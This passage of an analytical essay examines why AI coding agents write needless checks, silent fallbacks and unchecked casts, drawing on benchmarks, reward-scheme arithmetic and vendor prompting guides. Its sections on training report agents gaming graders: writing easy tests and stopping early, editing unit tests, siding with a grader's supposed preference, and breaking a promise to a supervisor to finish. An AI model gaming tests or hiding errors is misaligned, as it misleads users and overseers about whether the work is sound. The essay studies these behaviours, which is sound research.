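| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 29% | 9% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.44 | 29% | 10% | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 33% | 8% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.50 | 36% | 10% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.46 | 31% | 7% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.33 | 24% | 6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 25% | 5% | 14.8% |

The verbosity scores and the share of checkpoints solved come from Orlanski and colleagues. The two middle columns come from Snorkel AI, whose rule set has expanded to 341 patterns, so the columns don't add up exactly. Still, most of the flagged lines match a pattern and only a small part are duplicates, even though duplication drove the growth.

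In *Beyond Passing Tests*, Kadam (2026) ran SlopCodeBench and several other benchmarks on thirteen more recent models and found that maintainability rose with capability. This is some reason to expect the strongest current models to be less verbose, but maintainability covers more than verbosity, and the Claude scores in the table show the opposite trend.

### Asking agents to write fewer checks

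Orlanski and colleagues tried two prompts meant to improve the code. Their baseline prompt was only an instruction to write a program that fully solves the specification. The "anti-slop" prompt added a list of things to minimise, including "extra defensive checks or try/catch blocks that are abnormal" and "casts to get around type checking". Under the "plan-first" prompt, the agent was to plan, write a simple solution, cover all edge cases and then tidy the code.

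| Model and prompt | Solved, all tests | Solved, core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, baseline | 11.2% | 60.7% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, anti-slop | 11.2% | 57.1% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, plan-first | 8.2% | 62.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 | $0.68 |
| GPT-5.4, baseline | 10.7% | 62.8% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4, anti-slop | 9.2% | 61.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
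| GPT-5.4, plan-first | 9.7% | 63.3% | 0.39 | 0.30 | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.5, baseline | 14.8% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5, anti-slop | 9.2% | 63.3% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |
| GPT-5.5, plan-first | 8.2% | 67.3% | 0.29 | 0.25 | $1.61 |

Core tests cover only the behaviour that the specification states or demonstrates. The column for all tests includes hidden cases, error tests and every test from earlier checkpoints.

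The paper gives three different accounts of the improvement. The abstract says up to a third, one summary gives 62.3% for erosion and 34.8% for verbosity, and the detailed results give 57.6% and 35.6%. The detailed results match the table's figures for GPT-5.5 under the anti-slop prompt. "Up to a third" is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion. Orlanski and colleagues describe these as gains in initial quality, but the table's figures are averages over whole attempts.

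The prompts improved the initial code, but it still got worse as the agent added features. The only exception was GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt, which finished with better code than it started with.

The experiment also can't show how agents respond to a request for fewer defensive checks. The plan-first prompt contains the same list of things to minimise, so neither prompt tests planning or the list by itself. Besides checks and casts, the list names single-use variables, trivial wrapper functions and deep nesting. Several of these resemble patterns that the verbosity score counts, so the score could have fallen without the agents removing any checks. Kadam warns more generally, in a review of 628 studies, that optimising one automated measure of quality often improves the measure more than the code. In Kadam's own trials, single requests for better code increased the number of issues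 an analyser reported.

GPT-5.5 solved 29 of the 196 checkpoints under the baseline and 18 with the anti-slop prompt. The prompt may have caused the drop, since an agent told to avoid defensive checks could plausibly leave out some that the hidden tests require. But GPT-5.5 did slightly worse under the plan-first prompt, which includes an instruction to cover all edge cases, and GPT-5.3 Codex solved no fewer checkpoints with the anti-slop prompt than under the baseline. The difference of 11 could also be chance, because each combination was run only once and one early mistake can spoil every later checkpoint.

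### Whether code can have too few checks and too many

The two benchmarks differ in most of the ways that could affect their results. Li and colleagues tested small models from 2024 on single Java methods, while Orlanski and colleagues tested large models from 2025 and 2026 on whole Python programs. Model size alone makes a difference. The index was negative for 45.8% of methods written by the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder and 33.9% of those written by the 7-billion version. Today's assistants probably omit fewer conditions than the models tested for the 43.1% figure.

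Even if the models and tasks had been identical, the results wouldn't conflict, because missing and needless checks are separate quantities. Let *N* be the checks a program needs and *C* the checks it contains:

share missing = needed checks that are absent / *N*

share needless = checks present but not needed / *C*

The model's `withdraw` method lacks one of the two checks it needs, and three of the four checks it has are needless. A measure that adds up all the checks, as the Relative Robustness Index does, lets needless checks offset missing ones.

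Li and colleagues produced this combination themselves when they tried to fix the missing conditions. A language model writes code one small piece at a time, choosing among possible next pieces by their scores. In 69% of the places where a condition was missing, "if" was already among the model's top three candidates. So they raised the score of "if" whenever it ranked that high, with these results:

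| Model | Conditions per method, before | After | Share of human conditions present, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 1.37 | 2.87 | 35% | 41% |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 1.45 | 2.99 | 41% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.97 | 5.40 | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.76 | 2.93 | 43% | 50% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 1.83 | 4.27 | 41% | 48% |

The human methods averaged 2.03 conditions. After the change, the smaller Qwen model wrote more than twice that many but still left out half of the ones people had written. Some of the extra conditions may be useful checks that the human programmer missed, but they made little difference to the test results. The Qwen model's pass rate fell from 39.1% to 37.0%, while the larger DeepSeekCoder's rose from 45.7% to 47.8%.

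Asking for robust code had a smaller effect. When Li and colleagues prompted the models to validate input, check boundaries and handle errors, the average number of conditions changed by between −0.07 and +0.32, and the share of human conditions rose by at most 4 percentage points. The same prompt also included the instruction to "avoid throwing exceptions if possible", which is close to asking for hedged code.

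The evidence that both faults occur together is weaker for the large agents. Their code was redundant and failed many error tests, but much of the redundancy had nothing to do with checks, and nobody has matched particular checks to particular failures.

### Measuring what a check does

Both benchmarks also leave out what happens after a check fails. Four versions of `shipping_cost` illustrate how much this matters when an order arrives marked "UK":

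| Version | Conditions | Handlers | Result for the "UK" order |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 0 | Stops with `KeyError` |
| Broad catch that returns 0 | 0 | 1 | Ships free |
| `if` the country is not in the table, return 0 | 1 | 0 | Ships free |
| `if` the country is not in the table, raise an error | 1 | 0 | Stops with a clear message |

The last two versions contain the same condition, so the Relative Robustness Index can't distinguish between them. The first version has no checks but is safer than the two in the middle.

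A better measure would record how often programs fail silently. Researchers could use fault injection, which means breaking the things a finished program depends on, one at a time. In each run, the program either still gives the right result, reports the fault, or gives a wrong or missing result without reporting anything. If a program gives the right result despite 8 of 20 faults, reports 9 and fails silently on 3, its silent-failure rate is 3 out of the 12 faults it couldn't overcome, or 25%.

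The program would also need to run with nothing broken, because otherwise one that always reported an error would get a perfect score. Someone would also have to decide in advance which fallbacks are acceptable, such as starting without a memory the user never set up.

The same setup could find needless checks. Researchers would delete one check at a time and repeat all the runs. If nothing changes, the check is only a candidate for removal, because the result depends on the list of faults. For example, the empty handler in HBase marked "Will never happen" would have looked needless in every run that didn't include the largest possible timestamp.

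SlopCodeBench's error tests partly check whether a program hides errors, since they supply bad input and compare the program's response with the specification. But they work only through the command line or a web interface, so they can't trigger a failure in an internal function and check whether the surrounding code hides it. An agent's code could also pass all of them with a broad catch if the specification asks for a default value.

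## Why models write this way: developers' accounts and explanations from training

Most of the proposed explanations for why models write defensive checks began as remarks by programmers who use coding assistants every day. The best known came from Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, who posted on 9 October that models were "mortally terrified of exceptions", even extremely unlikely ones. Karpathy blamed reinforcement learning, the stage of training that scores a model's attempts and makes high-scoring kinds more likely.

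A second post showed a Python function that Karpathy had asked a model to write as a joke. It divides *a* by *b* and is padded with checks and log messages. Like other hedged code, it returns wrong results for valid inputs. One check returns infinity whenever *a* is very large, so dividing 10³⁰⁸ by itself gives infinity instead of 1. Another returns "not a number" whenever *b* is very close to zero, so the function can't divide 1 by 10⁻¹⁷, although Python can.

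Programmers describe the same habit in ordinary code. A typical complaint is about a function that, like `price`, returns 0 if its database query fails, and logs that this is to avoid breaking things. One person who replied to Karpathy had seen models insert made-up values so that a function could never fail. Another welcomed a newer model's defensive TypeScript after a "bonanza of swallowed exceptions" from earlier models.

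The Daily WTF, a site that collects bad code, published a stranger specimen. In shortened form:

```python
if test.title is None:
    logger.error("Invalid title")
    try:
        raise ValueError("Missing title in Test object.")
    except ValueError:
        pass
```

The code raises an error and discards it on the next line, so the program carries on with the invalid object. The article speculates that the programmer had told the model to raise an error if the field was missing. That would fit the code, which contains a `raise` but can't crash. But nobody has published the prompt, so the explanation is unconfirmed.

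For type escapes, the most useful account is *In Support Of Shitty Types* by Ronacher (2025), the creator of the Python web framework Flask. Agents handled Go's simple types well but struggled in TypeScript libraries with elaborate ones, where they responded to type errors with "all kinds of manipulations, none of which are helpful." In Ronacher's tests, an agent typically got its code running before it ran the type checker, then found many errors at once and sometimes got stuck in a loop trying to fix them. Ronacher doesn't mention casts, but a cast to `any` is an easy way out of that loop.

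These accounts are good evidence that the habit exists and that experienced programmers find it wastes their time, but poor evidence of how common it is, because people remember the handler that took an afternoon to debug and don't post about the many functions without one. They are even weaker evidence of what causes the habit. Karpathy began his post by saying he didn't know what the laboratories do in training.

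### Tests that punish a crash more than a wrong value

In reinforcement learning on code, a computer runs the model's programs against tests to work out each one's score, called the reward. Suppose a task is to add up the numbers in a file:

```python
def total(lines):
    result = 0
    for line in lines:
        try:
            result += int(line)
        except ValueError:
            pass
    return result
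```

If the test file ends with a blank line that the model didn't allow for, the version without a handler crashes and fails the test. The version with a handler skips the blank line and passes. It would also skip a line that read "1O0", with a letter O in place of a zero, but the test file contains no such line.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when this pays. Let the reward be 1 for passing and 0 for failing, whether the program crashes or returns a wrong value. A program has a fault with probability *p*. Without a fallback, faulty code crashes. With one, it passes anyway with probability *q*, as `total` did. But with probability *e* the tests demand an error, and then the fallback makes sound code fail. The chances of passing are:

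without a fallback: 1 − *p*

with a fallback: *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the gain from hiding errors:

gain = *pq* − (1 − *p*)*e*

With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.02, the gain is 0.06 − 0.016 = 0.044. The pass rate rises from 80% to 84.4%, so training favours the fallback. The gain disappears once *e* reaches *pq*/(1 − *p*), or 7.5%. It also disappears if the model gets good enough at the tasks. With *p* = 0.05 and the other numbers unchanged, hiding errors lowers the pass rate by 0.4 percentage points. However, developers tend to train on tasks their models still fail, which keeps *p* high.

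Some published reward schemes add to the gain by scoring a crash below a wrong answer, including those in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and *RLPF* (2026). *RLPF* explains that most programs fail early in training on hard tasks, so the model would have little to learn from if all failures earned the same reward. Its scheme therefore treats a program that runs but gives a wrong answer as closer to success than one that crashes. *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar ranking, but it trains a model that rewrites prompts, not the coding model. *COBALT* (2026) does not rank failures this way, because its correctness reward depends only on the share of tests passed.

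| Scheme | Program crashes | Program runs but passes no test | Program passes every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | −0.6 | −0.3 | +1 |
| *RLPF* | +0.05 | +0.10 | separate reward |
| *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning* | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| *COBALT* | −0.1 | −0.1 | +1 |

Under the first scheme, a fallback earns 1.6 more than a crash when it rescues faulty code and 0.3 more when it only produces a wrong value. It costs 1.3 when the tests wanted an error. With the same *p*, *q* and *e*:

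gain = 0.2 × (0.3 × 1.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) − 0.8 × 0.02 × 1.3 ≈ 0.117

If a crash also scored −0.3, the gain would be 0.057, so ranking crashes below wrong answers roughly doubles the gain. Tests would then have to require an error in about 13% of tasks to cancel it.

All this depends on which rewards developers actually use, and the companies behind the most popular assistants have published little about theirs. They may use plain pass-or-fail scoring, which *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) takes as its baseline. In its experiments, partial credit made the reward smoother but didn't raise the final share of problems solved, which gives developers a reason not to use it. Pass-or-fail scoring still produces the gain of 0.044, but not the extra gain from ranking failures.

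*CodeRL* (2022), an early result, also points the other way. It trained a model with a reward that was lower for crashes than for wrong answers, and the model's programs became more likely to contain run-time errors, mainly because fewer failed to compile and so more ran far enough to crash. This doesn't rule out that the model also learned to catch errors more often, but penalizing crashes evidently doesn't lead directly to programs that never crash.

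Developers' statements give the explanation some support. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, noted that training on automatic scores might favour work that a computer can score over things it can't easily score, such as the quality of documentation. Cosine's *Training Against Slop* (2026) states that developers typically optimise models to pass short-term tests. Cosine added penalties for unnecessary branching, duplication and dead code to its training, and its model then scored 5.6 percentage points higher on the Slop-Bench benchmark than the model it was built on.

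Cognition's *Introducing SWE-1.5* (2025), published about three weeks after Karpathy's post, promised "fewer unnecessary try-catch blocks" from a model trained to do more than pass tests. Both companies sell the models they describe, and neither announcement reports how many exception handlers their models write. Cognition also had senior engineers help supply better examples, so any improvement might have come from the examples instead of the rewards. Still, a developer that advertises fewer handlers has presumably seen too many and thinks training can reduce the number.

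### Models that respond to what they think a grader wants

The calculation assumes that training only strengthens whatever passed. A model might also learn a more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and producing that. Fu, in *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents*, reports seeing this while training agents. An agent would reason about which tests the evaluation would probably run, write a few easy ones, and stop as soon as they passed. It didn't alter tests or copy in expected answers. Fu reduced the problem by forcing the agent to keep going or by training on better examples, but found that the problem tended to be worse in larger models.

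*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this tendency directly. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. One behaviour it measured was writing defensive code, defined as code that wraps operations in `try` blocks that catch specific exceptions and return a fallback value. The alternative was code that fails fast through an assertion or an unguarded `raise`.

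The difficulty is that a model which wants to please users and one which wants to please its grader usually write the same code. So the researchers made the two wishes conflict:

1. They had a language model write thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and internal memos. In one set, OpenAI's automatic grader prefers `try` blocks and users prefer code that fails fast. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
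2. They trained one copy of the model on each set. The documents described only what graders and users prefer, and never showed an AI model acting on it.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often the code was defensive.

A model that follows the grader will write more `try` blocks in the first copy than in the second. Describing only the grader's preference wasn't enough, because models in early trials inferred that everyone else must want the same thing. The measure is a difference in log-odds:

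gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*b* / (1 − *b*))

Here *a* is the share of programs that are defensive when the grader supposedly likes defensive code, and *b* is the share when users supposedly do. If *a* were 60% and *b* were 20%, for example, the gap would be about 1.8. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's supposed preference over the users'.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They also tested two harmless style choices: single or double quotation marks, and loops or a more compact notation. Averaged over the three styles and 14 sets of tasks, the models sided with the grader more as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership, or set either of them against European law. The increase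 in siding with the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on a set of longer exercises.

Other models showed the same pattern. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to pass unit tests with no other supervision, and it had learned to edit the tests. Between loops and compact notation, the original model's choices shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference, while the test-editing version's shifted 86. The gap for defensive code also widened. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the corresponding figures were 2 and 15 points. In one set of tasks, Kimi almost never wrote a `try` block, regardless of what was in the documents.

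Another experiment more closely resembles the choice between an error and a fallback. An agent had to either break a promise to a supervisor to finish its task or admit failure. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents stated that graders reward finishing, and 9% when they stated that graders reward honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

These results show that a belief about graders can be enough to change how much defensive code a model writes, and that reinforcement learning can strengthen the response. They don't show that any real grader rewards `try` blocks, because the documents were false. The response also works in both directions, so a late o3 checkpoint that learned that graders reward failing fast should write fewer fallbacks. The evidence comes mostly from short tasks and from one training run of a model that is now old,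 and each figure comes from a single retrained copy.

### Users who accept code that runs

Twiss offered a different explanation alongside the missing-column experiment: assistants learn from whether users accept their suggestions, and inexperienced users reject code that stops with an error but accept code that runs, even if it fills a column with plausible numbers.

At least one company does train on acceptance. Cursor's Tab model suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model shows nothing. For a suggestion with a chance *p* of acceptance, the expected reward is:

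0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Suppose users would accept a plain lookup 20% of the time and the same lookup with a default value 30% of the time, because the plain one sometimes crashes when they try it. The expected reward would be −0.05 for the plain version and +0.05 for the version with a default, so training would teach the model to show only the version with a default. These acceptance rates are invented, and the article doesn't report any effect on error handling.

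*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor also trains Composer, the model behind its agent, on people's later responses. In one trial, this training raised the share of edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. It should discourage bad fallbacks that users notice. But most of the feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, while a silent failure like the free-accounts bug may take weeks to surface, and until then the faulty code receives the same reward as correct code.

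Composer also learned at one point to put off risky edits by asking questions, because the reward never penalized it for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Fallback values would be harder to spot this way, because adding them wouldn't reduce the number of edits.

The main objection is that acceptance training may be too rare to explain a habit that people report in many companies' models. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write that most other providers train on fixed datasets or use paid labellers. The explanation also applies less well to agents, which often run their own code many times before a user sees any of it.

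### Handlers copied from sample code

Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict a very large amount of existing text, including public code. Much of that code swallows errors. Yuan and colleagues found empty handlers in mature database systems, and even in their own tool. Tutorials may be worse, because a sample program is often a complete script that no other code calls, so a handler that catches everything and prints a message does little harm there. If a model copies the same lines into a function in the middle of a large program, the error doesn't reach the function's callers.

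A model that only imitated its training data should write about as much defensive code as people do, but developers' accounts describe much more. The small models that Li and colleagues tested used exception handlers about as rarely as people did. That result is consistent with imitation of ordinary code, but not with the idea that public code contains so many catch-all handlers that any model trained on it must overuse them.

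Models also differ in how often they handle errors, by more than similar training text would suggest. In *Is Vibe Coding the Future?* (2026), three models wrote 450 scripts for construction safety. Basic error handling appeared in 3.3% of GPT-4o-mini's scripts, 21.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 23.3% of Claude 3.5 Haiku's. Later training may explain the gap, but so may the training text, which each company selects differently. More error handling didn't come with more working code, since GPT-4o-mini's scripts ran successfully most often.

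Training text is more plausible as a partial explanation. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already writes occasionally, and sample code would supply the catch-all exception handlers that rewards could then reinforce. Models trained since 2025 have probably also read much code written by earlier models, which would pass the habit on even if companies had fixed their rewards.

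### Code the model cannot see

A model often writes a function without being given the code that calls it. The code it does have may not show whether an argument such as `customer` can be missing, and a check takes only one line. A careful programmer in their first week on a project might add the same check. On this view, hedged code is a sensible response to missing information, and the remedy is to give the model more of the program.

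Ronacher's experience is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because giving agents access to type information didn't help them much. The agents could look up the type of any value through a language server, a standard service that editors use, but this slowed them down and filled their limited context with detail. Ronacher thought that models had too little training in using language servers. The plain text of a compiler error worked better.

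Agents also write needless guards when they can see all the code. In SlopCodeBench, they could read every file of their own programs but still added checks like the unnecessary `if not matches`. They might not have reread their earlier work, though the programs were small enough to read.

Missing information is also an incomplete explanation because it can account for the `if` in `if customer is None: return 0`, but not for the `return 0`. Doubt about a value is a reason to test for it, but the test could just as easily raise an error.

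### Code that looks careful

Some training uses people or other language models to grade code by reading it. A reader can see an error handler at once but has to work out what it hides. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that contained real passwords and wrapped its parsing in catch-all blocks that silently discarded every error. The model judging it gave it 4 out of 5 and praised the error handling as defensive.

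Other judges are too strict. According to *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), Tong and Zhang found in 2024 that a language model used as an evaluator marked partly correct code too harshly because it lacked unnecessary error handling. Strict and lenient judges push a model in the same direction, because it gains by adding unnecessary handlers and loses nothing if they swallow errors.

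But graders don't consistently prefer longer or more elaborate code. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) altered surface features of programs and measured how much graders' assessments changed. A comment declaring the code correct had the largest effect, about 25 to 29 percentage points for two Llama models. Making code look more complex moved assessments by only 3.1 points on average, with no clear direction. Graders that work from a checklist for each task could discourage hedging. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), such graders flagged unnecessary edits as well as missing edge cases, even in changes that passed the tests.

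People's preferences are also unclear. The person who welcomed defensive TypeScript and the thousands who liked Karpathy's complaint presumably want different things from an assistant.

### What would separate the explanations

Several of these causes could operate at once, but they make different predictions:

| Proposed cause | What it predicts | An experiment that could count against it |
|---|---|---|
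| Tests punish crashes | Fallbacks become more common during reinforcement learning | Train two copies of a model and vary only how often tests demand an error |
| Users accept code that runs | Fallbacks are most common where faults take longest to appear | Compare rewards based on the first hour with rewards based on faults found months later |
| Sample code | The habit is as strong before reinforcement learning as after it | Count fallbacks in the same model at both stages |
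| Missing information | Guards become rarer when the model can see callers and accurate types | Give the same task with and without that code |
| Graders like careful-looking code | A handler that changes nothing raises the score | Add such handlers to finished programs and have them graded again |

Counting fallbacks before and after reinforcement learning would be the easiest of these for a developer, because it needs no new training. Højmark and colleagues already had an automatic test for defensive code and four stages of o3 to run it on. Running the same test on the models before they were trained on any invented documents could show how the habit changes through training. A rise would be evidence that sample code isn't the whole explanation, but it wouldn't show whether the cause was rewards based on tests or rewards for code that looks careful.

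Existing evidence helps a little with that distinction. GPT-5's answer to the missing-column prompt used the row number and contained no check or handler. A double cast through `unknown` looks careless to anyone who knows the language. A reward for code that runs or compiles explains both of these, and a wish to look careful doesn't explain either. A guard that never fires can't rescue a failing program, so tests give a model no reason to add it or to leave it out. Imitation, missing information and graders who like the look of caution are better candidates for explaining needless guards. Fallbacks and casts may therefore have a different main cause from needless guards, and a change to training that reduces the first two could leave the guards untouched.

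## Whether instructions, compilers and linters change the behaviour

Programmers can't retrain the assistants they use, but they can give them instructions, have them review their own changes, and set compilers and linters to reject certain code. Researchers have also tried sending agents measurements of their code while the agents work.

### Written instructions

A coding agent starts each session with standing instructions. Its developer writes some of them in the system prompt, and a team can add more in a file kept with its code, often named `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. Programmers who dislike hedged code typically tell the model to let errors reach the caller, to assume that required data exists, and never to invent a default value after an error.

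The developers now publish similar wording. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* recommends a prompt that bans broad catches and "success-shaped fallbacks", meaning default values that look like a successful result. The prompt also tells the model to avoid unnecessary casts such as `as any` and `as unknown as`. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tended to overengineer, so Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* suggests telling them not to add "error handling, fallbacks, or validation for scenarios that can't happen" and to validate data only where it enters from users or outside services.

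The two instructions apply to different code:

| Code | OpenAI's wording | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| A price lookup that returns 0 after any error | Forbids it | Allows it, since a lookup can fail |
| `if (items)` on a list that is never missing | Doesn't mention it | Forbids it |
| `invoice.due as unknown as Date` | Discourages it | Doesn't mention it |

Anthropic's wording also relies on the model to judge what can't happen, and the HBase developers who wrote "Will never happen" got that judgement wrong. OpenAI's wording tells the model not to return early on invalid input without logging, so a model could interpret it as allowing an early return if it logs a warning.

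OpenAI's prompt also requires the model to make every change pass the type checker and to proceed on reasonable assumptions. Both requirements push the model towards casts and guesses. But the prompt also lets it finish by stating an obstacle and asking a question instead of making an edit. That option may matter more than the ban, since GPT-5 cheated far less in ImpossibleBench when its instructions gave it a way to decline.

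OpenAI and Anthropic offer little evidence that their own wording works. OpenAI tuned its prompt on internal evaluations of correctness, quality and other goals, but reports no results for individual lines. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide for a newer model, repeats the line about needless error handling and also gives no figures.

The newest guidance is mixed. The coding prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* doesn't mention catches, fallbacks, casts or validation. OpenAI chose its examples to address behaviour it had seen in these models, so the omission may mean the models hedge less, or only that other problems seemed more pressing. In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar reports that the company removed over 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its coding agent, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, with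 no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. Shihipar doesn't specify whether the line about defensive code was among the cuts. If the evaluations mostly score programs by running tests, they probably wouldn't detect a few extra fallbacks.

One of the new instructions tells Claude to write code that reads like the code around it. In a project full of broad exception handlers, a model that follows this will write more of them.

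A team that adds its own rule should keep the file short, because Anthropic's *Best practices* warns that Claude ignores instructions when the file is too long. Anthropic also recommends telling the model what to do instead of what to avoid, and giving the reason. For `shipping_cost`, the rule might be "If a country is missing from the table, raise an error that names it, because a price of 0 means free shipping."

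### Whether agents follow instructions about logging

Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?*, checked whether agents in real projects follow instructions about logging, which is a neighbour of error handling. They took 4,550 agent pull requests in 81 projects from the AIDev dataset. For 1,308 of these, they could find a task description or an instruction file, and only 61 came with any instruction about logging:

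| Source of the instruction | Request | Pull requests | Agent complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | Add logging | 5 | 2 |
| Task description | Change logging | 8 | 3 |
| Task description | Remove logging | 2 | 0 |
| Instruction file | Add logging | 36 | 3 |
| Instruction file | Remove logging | 10 | 10 |

Ouatiti and colleagues report that agents failed to comply with 67% of constructive requests. They don't show how they calculated this figure, but it matches the result for requests in task descriptions, where agents failed to comply with 10 of 15, although two of those 15 were requests to remove logging. Across both sources, agents failed to comply with 41 of the 49 requests to add or change logging, or 84%.

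Neither figure is precise. With only 15 cases, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 88%. The instruction files add more cases, but some agents may never have received them. The study also seems to count a standing rule such as "log all errors" as broken whenever a change adds no logging, even if the change involved no errors to log. The ten successes are no more informative, because they all come from one project that told agents to delete their debugging messages before finishing, and the agents may not have written any.

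The result carries over to error handling in that neither a missing log message nor a needless fallback makes a test fail, so an agent that breaks either rule gets no signal from its tools. But a ban on fallbacks should be easier to follow than a request for logging, because an agent can obey it by writing less code. On the other hand, a fallback can help a faulty program pass its tests, which gives the agent a stronger incentive to break the rule. The agents in the study also ran on models from the time of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For these reasons, the study is weak evidence about how often current agents would ignore a rule against fallbacks, though it is a good reason for a team to check that its instructions work.

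### A second pass over the finished change

Once the model has finished, some programmers ask it to review its changes and replace any code that returns a placeholder after a failure with code that raises a descriptive error.

A second pass should work better than the instruction alone. When a model writes a feature, it has to handle the task, the existing code and perhaps a failing test, and the rule about fallbacks is one of many things in its context. On the second pass, it only has to check what the caller receives if a given line in the finished handler fails. If the handler contains `return 0`, the code shows that the caller receives 0. The model also no longer needs the fallback to get its code running, although removing it may expose a fault that the model then has to fix.

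Anthropic recommends asking most of its models to check their work against stated criteria before they finish, and reports that this reliably catches errors in code. It makes an exception for Claude Opus 5, which already checks its own work and may check too much if told to. For Fable 5, Anthropic reports that a separate copy of the model with a fresh context tends to critique work better than the model that produced it. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* explains that the assumptions behind the code don't influence the fresh copy's verdict. OpenAI recommends having its Codex agent review its changes for bugs and risky patterns.

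This advice concerns errors in general, and the claims about Claude come without figures. The model judge praised handlers that discarded every error, and a reviewer told only to look for bugs may also take a handler as a sign of care. It is therefore probably worth asking the reviewer explicitly whether any handler discards errors.

A second pass can also spoil good error handlers. Suppose a program has 100 handlers, of which 20 hide faults. If the second pass rewrites 70% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones, it fixes 14 handlers and spoils 8. One of those 8 might be the handler that lets a sale go through when the mail server is down. A trial would therefore have to count both kinds of change. It would also have to compare a model reviewing its own code with a fresh copy of the model reviewing the same code.

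### What compiler and linter rules catch

A rule in a compiler or linter doesn't depend on the model remembering it. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* describes Claude as aiming to act on the errors and warnings from any tool that a team provides, and a team can refuse to merge code until the warnings are gone. Ouatiti and colleagues recommend automatic checks for logging for this reason. But each rule covers only part of the problem:

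| Rule | What it reports | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| TypeScript's `noImplicitAny`, part of strict mode | A parameter with no declared type that the compiler can't infer | An `any` that someone wrote, or one that comes from `JSON.parse` |
| TypeScript's `strictNullChecks`, part of strict mode | Use of a value that may be null | A value from which `!` or a cast has removed the null |
| `no-explicit-any` | The type `any` written in the code | A double cast through `unknown` |
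| `no-unsafe-assignment` | An `any` value stored without a check | An `any` value cast to a specific type first |
| `no-unsafe-type-assertion` | A cast that narrows a type | A type test that doesn't test anything |
| Pylint's `broad-exception-caught` | `except Exception`, unless the handler raises an error | `except KeyError: return 0` |
| Checks for unused suppressions | A suppression comment with no error to suppress | A comment that hides a real error |

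Whether a linter catches an unchecked cast depends on which rules are enabled. The free-accounts program casts the service's reply with `(await response.json()) as User`. Strict mode accepts this line. `no-explicit-any` also accepts it because nobody wrote `any`, and `no-unsafe-assignment` accepts it because the value already has the type `User` when the program stores it. Only `no-unsafe-type-assertion` reports the cast.

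Banning `any` can also push a model towards a different cast. Take the invoice whose due date is really text. The compiler refuses to store text as a `Date`, and an agent might go through these attempts:

```ts
const due: Date = invoice.due as any;              // linter: don't use "any"
const due: Date = invoice.due as unknown;          // compiler: "unknown" is not a Date
const due: Date = invoice.due as unknown as Date;  // no errors
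```

Each edit is a reasonable response to the last message. The linter suggests `unknown` as a replacement for `any`, and if the agent tries a direct cast from text to `Date`, the compiler's error message itself mentions converting to `unknown` first. The final line passes the ban on `any`, but it is as false as the first one. The program needed a conversion:

```ts
const due = new Date(invoice.due);
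if (Number.isNaN(due.getTime())) throw new Error(`bad due date: ${invoice.due}`);
```

OpenAI's prompt names both casts, so its developers evidently expect models to use either. The prompt doesn't show how often banning one leads models to use the other, and that affects how a team should measure success. If a ban removes all ten casts to `any`, and the agent replaces six with proper conversions and four with double casts, the number of casts to `any` falls by 100% but the number of unchecked casts falls by only 60%.

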